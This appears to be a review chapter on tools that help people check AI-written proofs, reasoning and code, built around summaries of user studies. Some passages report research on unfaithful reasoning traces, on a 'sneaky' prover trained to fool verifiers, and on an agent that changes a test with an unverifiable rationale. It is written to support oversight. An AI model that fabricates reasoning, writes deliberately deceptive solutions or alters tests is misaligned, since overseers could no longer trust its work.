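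Seeing a whole proof marked as verified did not immediately make unsure students more confident. Their confidence rose as they compared each reading with what they had meant. That is the right order, because a green mark shows that a student's proof is correct only if the translation is accurate. Few wanted to see the underlying Lean code, and when the researchers showed it to them, 20 of the 23 said it told them nothing more that they needed. One of the other three learned from a comment in the code that the system had verified a step trivially, because both sides came to zero.

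Of the revisions that followed feedback, 52 led to progress, while 25 did not help or left the student stuck or on the wrong track. In 11 more, the student resubmitted the same proof or added detail just for the system. Students usually got stuck on error messages that were accurate but hard to understand. The experts judged that 61 of 97 messages about single steps identified the mistake as a human collaborator would. Only 3 of the 13 messages about why an otherwise correct proof was incomplete met that standard. Hints about the next step met it in 11 of 13 cases, because the researchers had prepared the lemmas behind them to match the course's marking scheme.

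### Where goal views break down

Automation can leave a goal view with no intermediate goals to show. Lean's `omega` command, which handles many problems in integer arithmetic, proves the repaired subtraction theorem in one step, and the panel jumps from the claim to "No goals". The jump does not make the proof less reliable, because the kernel has checked it. But if the user had also added the assumption a < b by mistake, it would contradict the theorem's existing assumption. Anything follows from a contradiction, so `omega` would close the goal just as quickly, and the panel would still show "No goals" even though the theorem applied to no numbers.

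In *Towards a Science of Interactive Proof Reading*, Shi, Pierce and Head studied this problem in Rocq, then called Coq. They asked four PhD students to repair a proof about search trees that relied heavily on automation. The researchers had planted a bug in a definition by replacing one variable with another. Two students found it, in about three and twelve minutes, and two did not. Three of the four took the automation apart by hand to see the intermediate steps, but only one of those three found the bug. The fastest student left the script alone, but said afterwards that less automation would have made the error more obvious. The study gives examples of what readers try, but four participants are too few to establish whether it works.

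The same team designed two remedies. A preview highlights the facts an automatic command is about to use, and a button expands a compressed command into separate steps, much as explorable proofs let a reader expand a step written in ordinary prose. Participants thought the preview would help them read other people's proofs but not write their own. People who oversee an AI prover also read proofs they didn't write, so the preview may help them too.

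Machine subgoals may also not correspond to any idea the user has. Beckert and Grebing, in *Interactive Theorem Proving*, model this gap by treating the user and the prover as two systems that take turns. The user has a rough plan and a simplified picture of the proof. She inspects the prover's state, updates her picture and chooses an action, and the prover then applies rules until it can go no further. This gap appears if the prover has applied too many rules for her to follow or if the result does not fit her plan, and she then has to inspect the proof repeatedly before she can decide what to do. In this model, she waits until the prover stops. OpenProver's user can interrupt it sooner, but she has to keep up with it to do so at the right moment.

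Beckert and Grebing looked for signs of the gap among nine intermediate and expert users of KeY, a system for verifying Java programs, and reported their first observations. KeY displays a proof as a tree and can leave many branches open when its automatic search stops. Almost all the users hid the intermediate steps or mentioned doing so. Some said that when the automation went too far, they cut the tree back to a point they understood and continued from there in a controlled way. So even experienced users sometimes discarded automatic proof steps because they couldn't relate them to their own plan.

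Showing every goal may not help a user who has too many to follow. Aitken and colleagues watched seven people prove a theorem about lists in HOL, another proof assistant, and asked them afterwards what they had looked at before each step. On average, people named the current goal for 79% of their steps and the current assumptions for 68%. They named earlier subgoals for only 12%, and four of the seven never did, though one person named them for half of their own steps. For a theorem of this size, the study is better evidence for a panel with the current goal than for a display of the whole tree.

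The participants also grouped their steps by purpose, for example "prepare for induction". Groups averaged 2.4 steps and 2.9 tactics. Aitken and colleagues therefore suggest showing a tree of such groups, which would be smaller than a tree of individual goals and closer to how people think about a proof. The named claims in a skeleton and the lemmas in a blueprint can also group steps by purpose, if whoever chose them had a human reader in mind. Rewarding an AI prover only for finished proofs does not particularly encourage it to choose them that way.

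### Formalizing proofs with and without AI

Collins and colleagues surveyed what people wanted from such tools and ran an experiment in which others used them. The survey, from late 2025, drew 40 responses, and they kept 31 after excluding people who had no experience of formalization or gave no substantial answers. Of the 27 who described how they would like to work in future, 66.7% wanted to use AI while keeping high-level creative or strategic control, 70.3% wanted to automate core parts of formalization, and 14.8% never wanted to use AI. Most respondents would thus choose the direction themselves and leave the details to a machine. They could do this with a skeleton or blueprint, but not with a time limit. The survey does not show that people with this kind of control judge proofs better.

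The experiment took place earlier, between May and August 2025. Access to AI raised the probability of a correct formalization by 0.30. The seven participants ranged from beginners to experts in Lean. Each had a week with AI tools and a week without, in random order, and worked on six problems in all, for a total of 42 trials. Experienced Lean users from the research team counted a trial as correct only if both the statement and the proof were right.

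AI added an estimated 7 minutes per problem, with a 95% confidence interval from 44 minutes saved to 57 minutes lost. Although the effect on time wasn't statistically significant, a study of this size could have missed a large effect.

Five of the seven participants did most of the work themselves and used AI for short completions or to look up lemmas. The sixth tried nine tools, and on one problem deleted most of the generated code and wrote a much simpler proof mostly unaided. The seventh left most of the work to AI, and in one five-minute stretch repeatedly told a coding assistant to "finish this" and accepted seven of its eight suggestions. The resulting formalization was correct but took about three times as long as the average for that problem, and it was the only one of the six that this participant got right.

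Because participants chose their own tools, the study cannot isolate the effect of goal views. The tools included chatbots, theorem search engines, code completion and automatic provers, and six of the seven participants combined several. Everyone kept a text editor and the Lean compiler in the week without AI, so the 0.30 is the benefit of adding AI to a setting that already included Lean's own feedback.

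One of the incorrect submissions would also have gone unnoticed in a goal view. The task was to find all solutions of 12x ≡ 9 (mod 15), meaning all whole numbers x for which 12x and 9 leave the same remainder when divided by 15. The solutions are the numbers of the form 5n + 2. The participant stated and proved that every solution has this form, but omitted the converse, that every number of this form is a solution. No goals remained because the formal statement did not include the converse.

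## Showing the reasoning behind a solution

A goal view shows what a prover still has to do, but it shows little about why the finished steps are right. An overseer needs the argument to judge a solution, and an interface can display the same argument in very different forms.

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a word problem. A bathroom floor is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, and each tile measures 6 inches. How many square feet is the floor? It measures 60 by 120 inches, or 5 by 10 feet, so the answer is 50. A model that divided by 10 instead of 12 when converting inches to feet would answer 72.

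### Five forms of display

When the model writes its steps in plain text, the reader has to find the faulty division among the sentences and remember where the 60 and the 120 came from.

A second form shows one step at a time, with buttons for moving forward and back. The reader can concentrate on the conversion, but may have to go back to see the numbers that went into it.

The third form is pseudocode, which looks like a program but is there for people to read. Each line calculates a variable, and the display shows its value:

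```
width_in  = 10 * 6                 # 60
length_in = 20 * 6                 # 120
width_ft  = width_in / 10          # 6
length_ft = length_in / 10         # 12
area      = width_ft * length_ft   # 72
```

In a graph, each quantity is a box, and an arrow runs from each quantity to any others the model calculated from it. If the model had never used the length, no arrow would lead out of its box, which is easier to notice than a missing sentence.

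The fifth form links a written proof to a Lean version that the computer can run. The reader picks a number, and the display shows how each step of the proof applies to that number. The first four forms show one finished calculation, while this one lets the reader try others.

### Finding errors in word problems

Zhou and colleagues compared the first four forms in an experiment with undergraduates. They used 500 solutions to school-level word problems, each four to seven steps long. Fifty solutions were correct, and the other 450 contained one of nine types of error, such as a wrong operation or a missing step. A language model converted each solution into all four forms, using fixed templates to keep the content the same.

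The researchers recruited 129 students and dropped four whose times suggested guessing or distraction. Each student saw ten solutions in one randomly assigned form, with no time limit, and judged whether each was correct. Students who called a solution wrong also had to name the faulty step.

| Display | Correct judgements | Faulty step located | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
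| One step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Pseudocode | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

All three interactive forms beat plain text on accuracy (p = 0.047, 0.023 and 0.003 after correction for multiple comparisons). They did not differ significantly from each other, and no form was significantly faster than another.

These figures are less informative than they look, because every student saw nine wrong solutions and one right one. A student who answered "wrong" every time would have scored 90%, better than the average in any group. An interface could therefore have raised accuracy just by making people more suspicious. For example, the graph's 85.6% could mean that students caught 85% of the wrong solutions and rejected 9% of the right ones, which would be excellent. It could also mean that they caught 90% of the wrong solutions but rejected 54% of the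 right ones, which would make the display useless for most purposes.

The hit rates probably did improve. Nine in ten solutions were wrong, so an accuracy of 73.5% means the plain-text group caught at most 82% of the errors, while the graph group must have caught at least 84%. The results for locating errors also suggest an improvement. Someone who calls every solution wrong still has to find the faulty step, and a random guess among four to seven steps would succeed only 14% to 25% of the time.

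The false-alarm rates remain almost unknown because each group judged only about 31 correct solutions in total. If three of those judgements were false alarms, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 3% to 25%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that a balanced test of all nine error types would have required 18 solutions per person, which they considered too tiring. But they could have given each student five wrong solutions and five right ones, and varied the error types between students, without making the test longer.

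There are also mistakes in the statistics. Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for accuracy, locating the faulty step, and time. The statistic depends on how participants rank on each measure, so three identical values are very unlikely, and at least two are probably copying errors. One follow-up result, a Mann–Whitney U of 300.8, is impossible as printed. U counts pairs of participants, with ties as halves, so it can only be a whole number or end in .5.

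Even if the numbers are right, they don't show that graphs or pseudocode are better than prose. All three interactive displays also had a second panel with the problem in view, a summary of its key numbers, and a colour for each variable. The plain-text version had none of these. Since three very different forms produced similar results, the features they shared may account for much of the benefit.

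### A balanced test of highlighting

The colours came from *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), which had language models highlight the facts in a question and mark where the solution used them. Sixty-three students then judged solutions to arithmetic and reading problems, with a limit of two minutes per solution. Half of the solutions in the pool were wrong, and each student saw either only highlighted solutions or only plain ones.

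| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 72.2% | 21.2% | 62.4 s |
| Highlighted text | 54.8% | 15.5% | 47.3 s |

Highlights made students faster and less likely to reject correct solutions, but also made them miss far more errors. Their signal detection criterion c rose from about 0.10 to 0.45, meaning they accepted solutions more readily, and their sensitivity d′ fell from about 1.4 to 1.1.

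Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right, so highlights could still raise accuracy in practice. By their figures, this would happen whenever fewer than about a quarter of the solutions are wrong. If 50 of 1,000 solutions were wrong, highlights would prevent about 54 rejections of correct solutions and let about 9 more errors through, a good trade for homework answers but not for code that controls a pacemaker.

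The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why their results diverge. Zhou's students had unlimited time, saw mostly wrong solutions and had to name the faulty step, which required them to check the steps. Still, the result for highlights is a reason to doubt that Zhou's displays would do as well with a balanced set of correct and wrong solutions.

### Running a proof on examples

In *Explorable Proofs*, Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026) built the fifth form of display. One of their theorems is that if x is an integer greater than 2, then x² − 1 is not prime. The written proof sets n = x² − 1 and factors it into r = x − 1 and s = x + 1. Since r > 1, multiplying both sides by s gives n > s. Since s is also greater than 1, it is a factor of n strictly between 1 and n.

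The reader moves a slider to choose x, and the display works out every step:

| Step | x = 5 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| n = x² − 1 | 24 | 3 |
| r = x − 1 | 4 | 1 |
| s = x + 1 | 6 | 3 |
| r > 1 | true | false |
| n > s | true | false |

At x = 2, the theorem's assumption fails and the factor r is 1, so s is no longer smaller than n. The reader can see from this where the proof depends on the assumption.

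To produce this, a coding agent first writes a Lean proof that follows the written one, with a named `have` claim for each intermediate result. A language model then matches those claims to the sentences of the written proof. When the reader chooses x = 2, the system adds that assumption to a copy of each claim and has Lean simplify it, so that n = x² − 1 becomes n = 3. It evaluates the claims separately, so a failure in one does not hide the others. Finally, it puts Lean's values into short sentences that a language model has written with blanks for the numbers.

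The reader can also click on a claim to see which earlier steps it uses. The system finds these links by comparing the proof states before and after each Lean command. For one proof in the study, it recovered 19 of 22 links correctly.

Sixteen computer science students each studied one pair of theorems with this tool and another pair with a written proof and Google's Gemini chatbot. The researchers supplied ready-made prompts for the chatbot, including one that asked it to work through the proof on a chosen number. After 15 minutes with each pair, the students answered questions from memory.

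A grader who did not know which tool each student had used scored the answers from 0 to 3. The average was 2.59 with explorable proofs and 1.67 with the chatbot (p = 0.001). An instructor, who also did not know the tool, compared the students' descriptions of the proofs and preferred those written with explorable proofs in 77.5% of comparisons for one task and 90% for the other.

The students were no better at putting scrambled proof steps in order with explorable proofs than with the chatbot. They placed 59.0% of the steps in the right position with explorable proofs and 63.9% with the chatbot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With either tool, they put more than 93% of pairs of steps in the right relative order, so that measure left little room for improvement.

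Some of the questions suited the tool, such as why the theorem fails for x = 2 and whether its assumption could be weaker. A student who had moved the slider would have seen the answer to the first and might have found the answer to the second, which is that the claim holds for every integer except 2 and −2. This makes the comparison a little unfair as a general test of understanding, but an overseer has good reason to ask such questions about an unfamiliar theorem.

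Students tried an average of 10.8 examples with the slider and input box, but asked the chatbot only 2.8 questions. Kambhamettu and colleagues suggest that the speed of trying examples may explain much of the benefit, along with the tool's novelty and the brevity of its examples. The slider for x probably helps because each movement changes intermediate steps that the reader can see and compare. A temperature slider is just as quick to move, but its user sees only whether the next run succeeded.

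The study measured comprehension, and no part of it asked students to find a wrong proof. One of its own proofs suggests why the two can come apart. The second theorem in the same task concerns xⁿ + 1, where x is greater than 1 and n is an odd number greater than 1. Its proof has to show that

s = xⁿ⁻¹ − xⁿ⁻² + … − x + 1

is greater than 1. The proof argues that each positive term is at least 1, which ignores the negative terms. The conclusion is nevertheless true, because each power of x is larger than the one subtracted right after it. A reader who tries x = 2 and n = 3 will see s = 4 − 2 + 1 = 3, and every other permitted example will also confirm the claim. Examples can expose a false claim, but not a bad argument for a true one.

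Lean would reject the bad argument, so the AI that writes the Lean proof may silently replace it, as the chatbot did with the cubic. Kambhamettu and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a proof that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n. The written proof factored the expression, while the Lean proof substituted n = 2k + 1. They warn that if a link or a sentence template is wrong, readers may trust the error more because the tool is based on a formal proof.

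### Reasoning that did not produce the answer

One objection to displaying a model's reasoning is that the text may not describe how the model reached its answer. Researchers call a reasoning trace "faithful" if it does.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested this with pairs of opposite questions. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs, and in one trace it explained that India is in the northern hemisphere. When they asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In one trace it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents.

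Each trace looks reasonable alone. The problem appears only when someone compares the two, which an overseer who asks one question will not do.

The researchers repeated this for 4,834 pairs of questions. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was far more accurate on one version than on the other and its errors matched a general tendency to answer yes or no to such questions. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a change in wording may have led a model to recall different facts, but they found signs of the bias inside the models before the reasoning began.

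A larger budget did not help Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its rate rose slightly when the token limit went from 1,024 to 64,000, partly because it invented reasons for answers to questions it had previously declined to answer. A user who raises the effort level to get more careful reasoning may sometimes get invented reasons instead.

The low rates for reasoning models are encouraging, but they cover only one kind of unfaithfulness. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that models sometimes reached correct answers to hard mathematics problems through plainly illogical steps, then presented the results as if they had proved them. When the researchers gave a model such a step in a separate run, it classified the step as illogical. In their commercial systems, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also generally show users what appears to be a summary instead of the trace.

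How much this matters depends on what the overseer wants from the trace. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, distinguish an account of how a model reasoned from a solution that people can check. If the displayed steps form a valid proof, the theorem is true however the model found them. Code can also be checked without knowing how the model reasoned. Suppose the agent working on the booking program changes a test and writes in its trace that the old test used an outdated date format. The overseer can't tell whether this was the real reason, but she can see from the diff whether the test still tries to book one room twice.

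### Explanations that persuade

Another objection is that a well-written explanation may make people accept an answer whether or not it is right. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao says that bad mathematicians also used to write badly, which warned readers, but that "AI has broken that signal".

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could not easily check the answers. They recruited high school graduates and showed them problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people, and each saw a different explanation or none:

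| Shown with the answer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.8% | 39.6% |
| Full reasoning trace | 46.0% | 25.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 49.0% | 34.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 42.0% | 26.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 53.1% | 32.3% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces make people accept more answers, whether right or wrong, and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this for traces. People who saw the trace accepted more of the right answers than people who saw nothing, but no more of the wrong ones. Accuracy with the trace was 60.4%, the same as with arguments for and against.

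The results for one-sided arguments fit the objection better, since people who read them caught slightly fewer errors than people who saw no explanation. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between two hit rates has a margin of error of about 14 points. All the differences between showing an explanation and showing none were smaller than that.

When participants said that a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they said the trace had not helped, they accepted 35.6% of the answers and judged 66.7% correctly. An overseer's feeling that a trace helped is therefore poor evidence that she judged the answer correctly.

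Earlier work on general knowledge questions also supports the objection. As Palod and colleagues report, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers. Inconsistencies within an explanation reduced reliance on wrong answers, as did links to sources. The questions were unusually hard, and participants agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers even without an explanation or sources. People would probably agree with fewer wrong answers on easier questions, but an overseer of AI-written mathematics will often face questions that are too hard for her.

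### Making a check cheaper

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, whom Zhou and colleagues also cite, reply to both objections. They argue that an explanation is useful when it helps people verify an answer, which merely plausible reasoning does not do. On this view, an explanation should be judged by comparing how much work it takes to check the answer with it and without it.

If the model gives only the answer 72 for the bathroom floor, the reader has to solve the problem again to check it. With the pseudocode, the reader only has to check whether a foot has ten inches. An assurance that the model used a standard conversion saves no work, because the reader would still have to do the conversion to verify it.

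This may explain why Zhou's displays helped. The students knew enough arithmetic to check every step, and the displays made the steps easier to find. Palod's participants often lacked the knowledge to check a step even when they could find it, so explanations were less useful to them. When they said they already knew the answer, they did best with no explanation, at 80% accuracy, though these cases were a small minority of the judgements.

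Arguments against an answer can also make it easier to check if they are specific. In one example from Palod and colleagues, a model gave the right value for an integral, and the argument against its answer was that the result would change if one intermediate integral were −1 instead of 1. This was not evidence of a mistake, but it gave a capable reader a single value to check, which a vague warning about possible algebra errors would not have done.

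The highlighting experiment is harder to reconcile with this reply. Its students could do the arithmetic, and the highlights showed them where each number came from, yet they caught fewer errors. Perhaps they took the matching colours as a sign that the solution was right and skipped the calculation, even though a correctly copied number can still go into a wrong formula. If so, the highlights made it easier to check the facts used in the solution, but not the reasoning that followed.

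Lean's values in an explorable proof are less open to this problem because a program calculates them from input the reader chooses. Similarly, Tao told Live Science that requiring AI systems to write their proofs in a formal language would, in principle, solve most of the problem of convincing but wrong arguments. The risk of misformalization would remain.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

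Another approach is to change the solution instead of the display. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained a model on grade-school word problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became almost unreadable. Contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate.

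The researchers then added a second, much smaller model, the verifier. In each round of training, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The larger model, the prover, then played two roles. It earned a reward in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier rated as convincing, and in its "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier rated as convincing. The next verifier also trained on these solutions, so it could learn from errors that the previous one had missed.

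Kirchner and colleagues describe the goal with two terms from the theory of computation. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them (a false-alarm rate of zero). Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover trying to deceive it (a hit rate of 100%). Neither people nor language models reach these limits, so the researchers aimed to approximate them.

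The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those of the model before training, and more of them were correct. But the prover solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness. The researchers call this loss the legibility tax.

Training worked when the verifier had been trained with about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the prover. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, although the researchers could not rule out poor training settings as the cause.

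In a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as flawed, the contractors' accuracy on the sneaky solutions fell over the rounds, which suggests that the deceptive prover learned to fool people too. There is better evidence that people can check the honest solutions, but it covers only short arithmetic problems and models from the GPT-4 family.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose a way to avoid the legibility tax, which is the accuracy a model gives up in order to write clearly. They first train one model, the solver, only to get the right answer. They then train a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solution in a form that is easy to check, while keeping its answer.

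A translator could keep the solver's answer but replace its argument. If the new argument is valid, an overseer can still use it to check whether the answer is right. But if she is deciding whether to rely on the solver for future problems, she may credit the solver with reasoning that the translator supplied.

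## Showing what generated code does, step by step

An overseer can run a program, and the values it calculates along the way may reveal a fault that is hard to see in the code or the final answer. Suppose a shop owner asks an AI system for the average value of an order. One table lists 1,000 orders, each with a product number and a quantity. Another lists products and prices. The system writes this Python code:

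```python
joined = orders.merge(products, on="product_id")
joined["value"] = joined["quantity"] * joined["price"]
average = joined["value"].mean()
```

The first line joins each order to its product in the products table and adds the price. But that table has one row for every category a product belongs to, so a lamp sold under both "garden" and "lighting" appears twice. Forty orders are for products listed twice, and the join duplicates each of these orders, so the result has 1,040 rows.

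The true average is $50. The 40 copied orders average $80, so the program returns (1,000 × 50 + 40 × 80) / 1,040 = $51.15. That figure is plausible, but the row count of 1,040 is a sign of the error, because adding prices to 1,000 orders should leave 1,000 orders. A higher effort setting might lead the model to look for duplicates, but the owner couldn't tell from the average whether it had.

She may also never think to look at the row count. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes an earlier study of 22 professional analysts, who first checked what an AI tool had done and then examined the data when something looked wrong. An interface can present the evidence earlier by splitting the task into steps with stated assumptions, showing values as the code runs, or asking the user about small test cases.

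### Editable steps and assumptions

*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) began with a study of 15 people analysing data with ChatGPT. Of their 301 prompts, 36 corrected an assumption the AI had made. People often had to infer these assumptions from the code, and they lost track of them as the conversation grew.

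The researchers then built two tools that write the assumptions down. The stepwise tool presents one subgoal at a time, with assumptions and planned actions that the user can edit before the tool writes and runs the code for that step. The phasewise tool covers the whole task at once. It lists assumptions about each relevant column of the data, then a plan, then the code, and the user can edit all three. With either tool, the shop owner might read "each product appears once in the products table" and correct it, but only if the model writes that assumption down.

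Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in Python tried both tools and a chat tool, all running on GPT-4 Turbo. They did two tasks with each tool and had 15 minutes per task. The researchers had adjusted the data so that the AI's first attempt at each task always failed, with two faults to find. In one task, the AI had to list the five best-rated Nivea products, but it missed the company's sub-brands and misread the ratings. If a participant declared a task finished while a fault remained, the experimenter gave a hint.

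| | Chat | Stepwise | Phasewise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, of 36 | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| Hints needed | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| Average time | 543 s | 588 s | 658 s |

The completion rates look high partly because of the hints. On 31 occasions people thought they had finished when they hadn't. They needed fewer hints with the two new tools, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.606). The times did not differ significantly either, and there were too few incomplete tasks to compare.

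The tools differed much more clearly in people's impressions. People felt more in control with the stepwise tool (p = 0.001) and the phasewise tool (p = 0.004) than with the chat, and found it easier to intervene and to verify the results. They also felt more overwhelmed by information with the phasewise tool than with the chat (p = 0.008). The study is therefore good evidence that editable steps make people feel more in control, but whether they help people catch more errors remains uncertain, because an experiment with 36 tasks per tool could have missed a moderate benefit.

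All three tools let users inspect the values of variables, and the chat tool listed its assumptions too, though users couldn't edit them. The study therefore didn't compare showing intermediate work with hiding it. Being able to edit assumptions may still matter for accuracy. One participant reported tending to go along with the fixed assumptions in the chat but becoming more critical when they could be changed.

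### Values while the code runs

In live programming, the editor displays the values each line calculates and updates them whenever the code changes. The shop owner would see the row count, 1,040, next to the join without asking for it. In an ordinary editor she could print the count, but she would need a reason to check it.

In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested this with an editor called LEAP. Eight people used it with live values, and nine used a version with a "Run" button and an output panel. Everyone received five AI suggestions for each of two tasks and had ten minutes per task. The first task was to find the most common pair of adjacent letters in a string, breaking ties alphabetically, and none of the suggestions was correct. The second was to calculate statistics from a table of data about dogs, and two of the suggestions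 were correct.

Three people showed overreliance in the letter task by accepting a wrong program. In the dog task, three ran out of time before working out which suggestions were right. Ferdowsi and colleagues count this as underreliance, although running out of time isn't quite the same as rejecting correct code. All six failures occurred in the group without live values.

The difference was not significant for either task (p = 0.206). With only three failures among 17 people on each task, no split between the groups could have been significant. Five of the nine people without live values failed at least one task, including one who failed both, compared with none of the eight who had live values. A test on those counts gives p ≈ 0.03, but it combines two kinds of failure, and the comparison was chosen after the results were known. The study is a promising pilot that needs repeating with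 more people.

One of the three participants who accepted a wrong program relied on an incorrect comment in the code that ties were resolved alphabetically. Another never ran the code. Five of the eight people with live values found the fault by noticing that two letter pairs had the same count, while only one person in the other group found it from intermediate values.

In the dog task, people with live values reported lower mental demand, effort and frustration. There was no such effect in the letter task, perhaps because everyone with live values went on to debug a faulty program. People with live values also spent less time in the suggestion panel during the dog task, about 14% compared with 30% for the others (p = 0.02).

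Spending less time on the code is reasonable if the program only has to work once, as participants assumed about the dog task. But live values show only what happens in the current run. If nobody had ordered a lamp or any other product with two categories this month, the join would return 1,000 rows and the shop's program would look correct until someone ordered such a product.

### Tests that separate possible meanings

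Some faults come from an ambiguous request. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The user might want [1, 2, 3, 4], with one 2 kept, or [1, 3, 4], with both 2s removed. Only the user can decide which is right, and she can do it by looking at the two results.

A tool called TiCoder asks such questions automatically. It has a language model write several candidate programs and several tests, and runs every test on every program. It then shows the user the test that comes closest to splitting the programs evenly between passing and failing. Each test's score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger, so a test that two of five programs pass scores 2/3, and a test that all five pass or all five fail scores 0. The user says whether the displayed result is right, and TiCoder removes the programs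 that are inconsistent with her answer.

For the shop, a test might contain an $80 order for the lamp that appears twice and a $20 order for something else. The owner can confirm, without reading any code, that the average should be $50. Her answer would rule out the faulty program, which counts the lamp order twice and returns $60.

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik et al., 2024) reports a study of TiCoder with 15 programmers, most of them from universities. Each task had one correct program and four faulty ones written by GPT-3.5, and participants had to find the correct one. They did one task with no tests, one in which they judged two tests as pass or fail, and one in which they supplied the correct output for each test.

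| | No tests | Judging tests | Supplying outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Mental load (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Average time | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |

Judging tests improved accuracy significantly (p = 0.001), while the smaller improvement from supplying outputs was not significant. Both versions reduced mental load, and neither significantly changed the time taken. The percentages are presumably estimates from the researchers' statistical model, since 84% of 15 people is not a whole number.

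People who judged the tests correctly also had fewer programs left to choose from. A random guess is right 20% of the time with five programs and 25% to 33% of the time with the three or four that remained, which explains only a small part of the increase from 40% to 84%. Participants could also run the tests on the remaining programs, and the study can't separate the benefit of running the tests from the benefit of thinking about the questions.

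Participants found it easier to judge an answer than to produce one. In one task, the program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. When TiCoder displayed 0 as the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6], everyone agreed. Half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. Seeing the right answer may have reminded people to start from 0, but Fakhoury and colleagues point out that they might not have caught the mistake if the tool had displayed 3. After such a mistake, TiCoder removes every correct program, so users need a way to skip a question they are unsure about.

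### Descriptions of code in plain language

The LEAP, TiCoder and Kazemitabaar studies all used models that are several generations old, on tasks of at most 15 minutes. Nobody appears to have repeated the LEAP or Kazemitabaar studies with current models. Current models make fewer mistakes on short exercises, so overseers would see a larger share of correct programs, and false alarms would matter more.

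The misunderstandings that TiCoder addresses still occur. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, studied 394 bugs in code by Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They judged that a person could recognize about 82% of them from a plain-language description of the code's behaviour. Of these, 44% to 47% arose because the request left something unspecified. For instance, a model might return a default value where the user expected an error message.

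The VLP tool lets users review a description of Python code in restricted English instead of the code itself. It translates most of the code by fixed rules, so a wrong condition in the code also appears in the description, whereas an ordinary AI-written summary might omit it. VLP highlights lines that may not match the request and prompts the user about them. After the user approves the description, a model checker searches for inputs that make the code violate the properties stated in the description.

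VLP raised the share of correct programs on two benchmarks and did better than TiCoder. Depending on the benchmark and model, the share started between 28.7% and 73.2% and rose to between 65.4% and 93.5%. The "users" in these tests were language models that could see a correct solution, so real users would probably do worse.

Yuan and colleagues also ran a study with eight people, four of whom had little programming experience. They used VLP, TiCoder and two other methods on eight tasks that GPT-5.4 had initially got wrong. VLP gave the best trade-off between time spent and correct programs. The study had only 16 sessions per method, so it is weak evidence that descriptions work better than tests, and it doesn't contradict the finding that tests work better than reading code alone. It also couldn't measure how often the tools lead people to reject or damage correct code, because every initial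 program was wrong.

### Specifications for verified programs

A user can also review a formal specification and leave the code to a verifier. Dafny, for example, is a programming language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove that a program meets its specification for every permitted input. AI systems can now supply much of the proof. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports that its agent verified 725 of the 782 programs in a standard benchmark. The user still has to check whether the specification is right.

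A specification can be too weak, like the one for sorting that an empty list satisfied, or so strong that it blocks a correct program, as *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) points out. The shop owner might require the joined table to have as many rows as the orders table. This would catch the lamp problem, but it is too weak. If 40 other orders were for discontinued products missing from the products table, the join would drop those 40, duplicate the lamp orders and still return 1,000 rows. She would do better to require each order number to appear exactly once.

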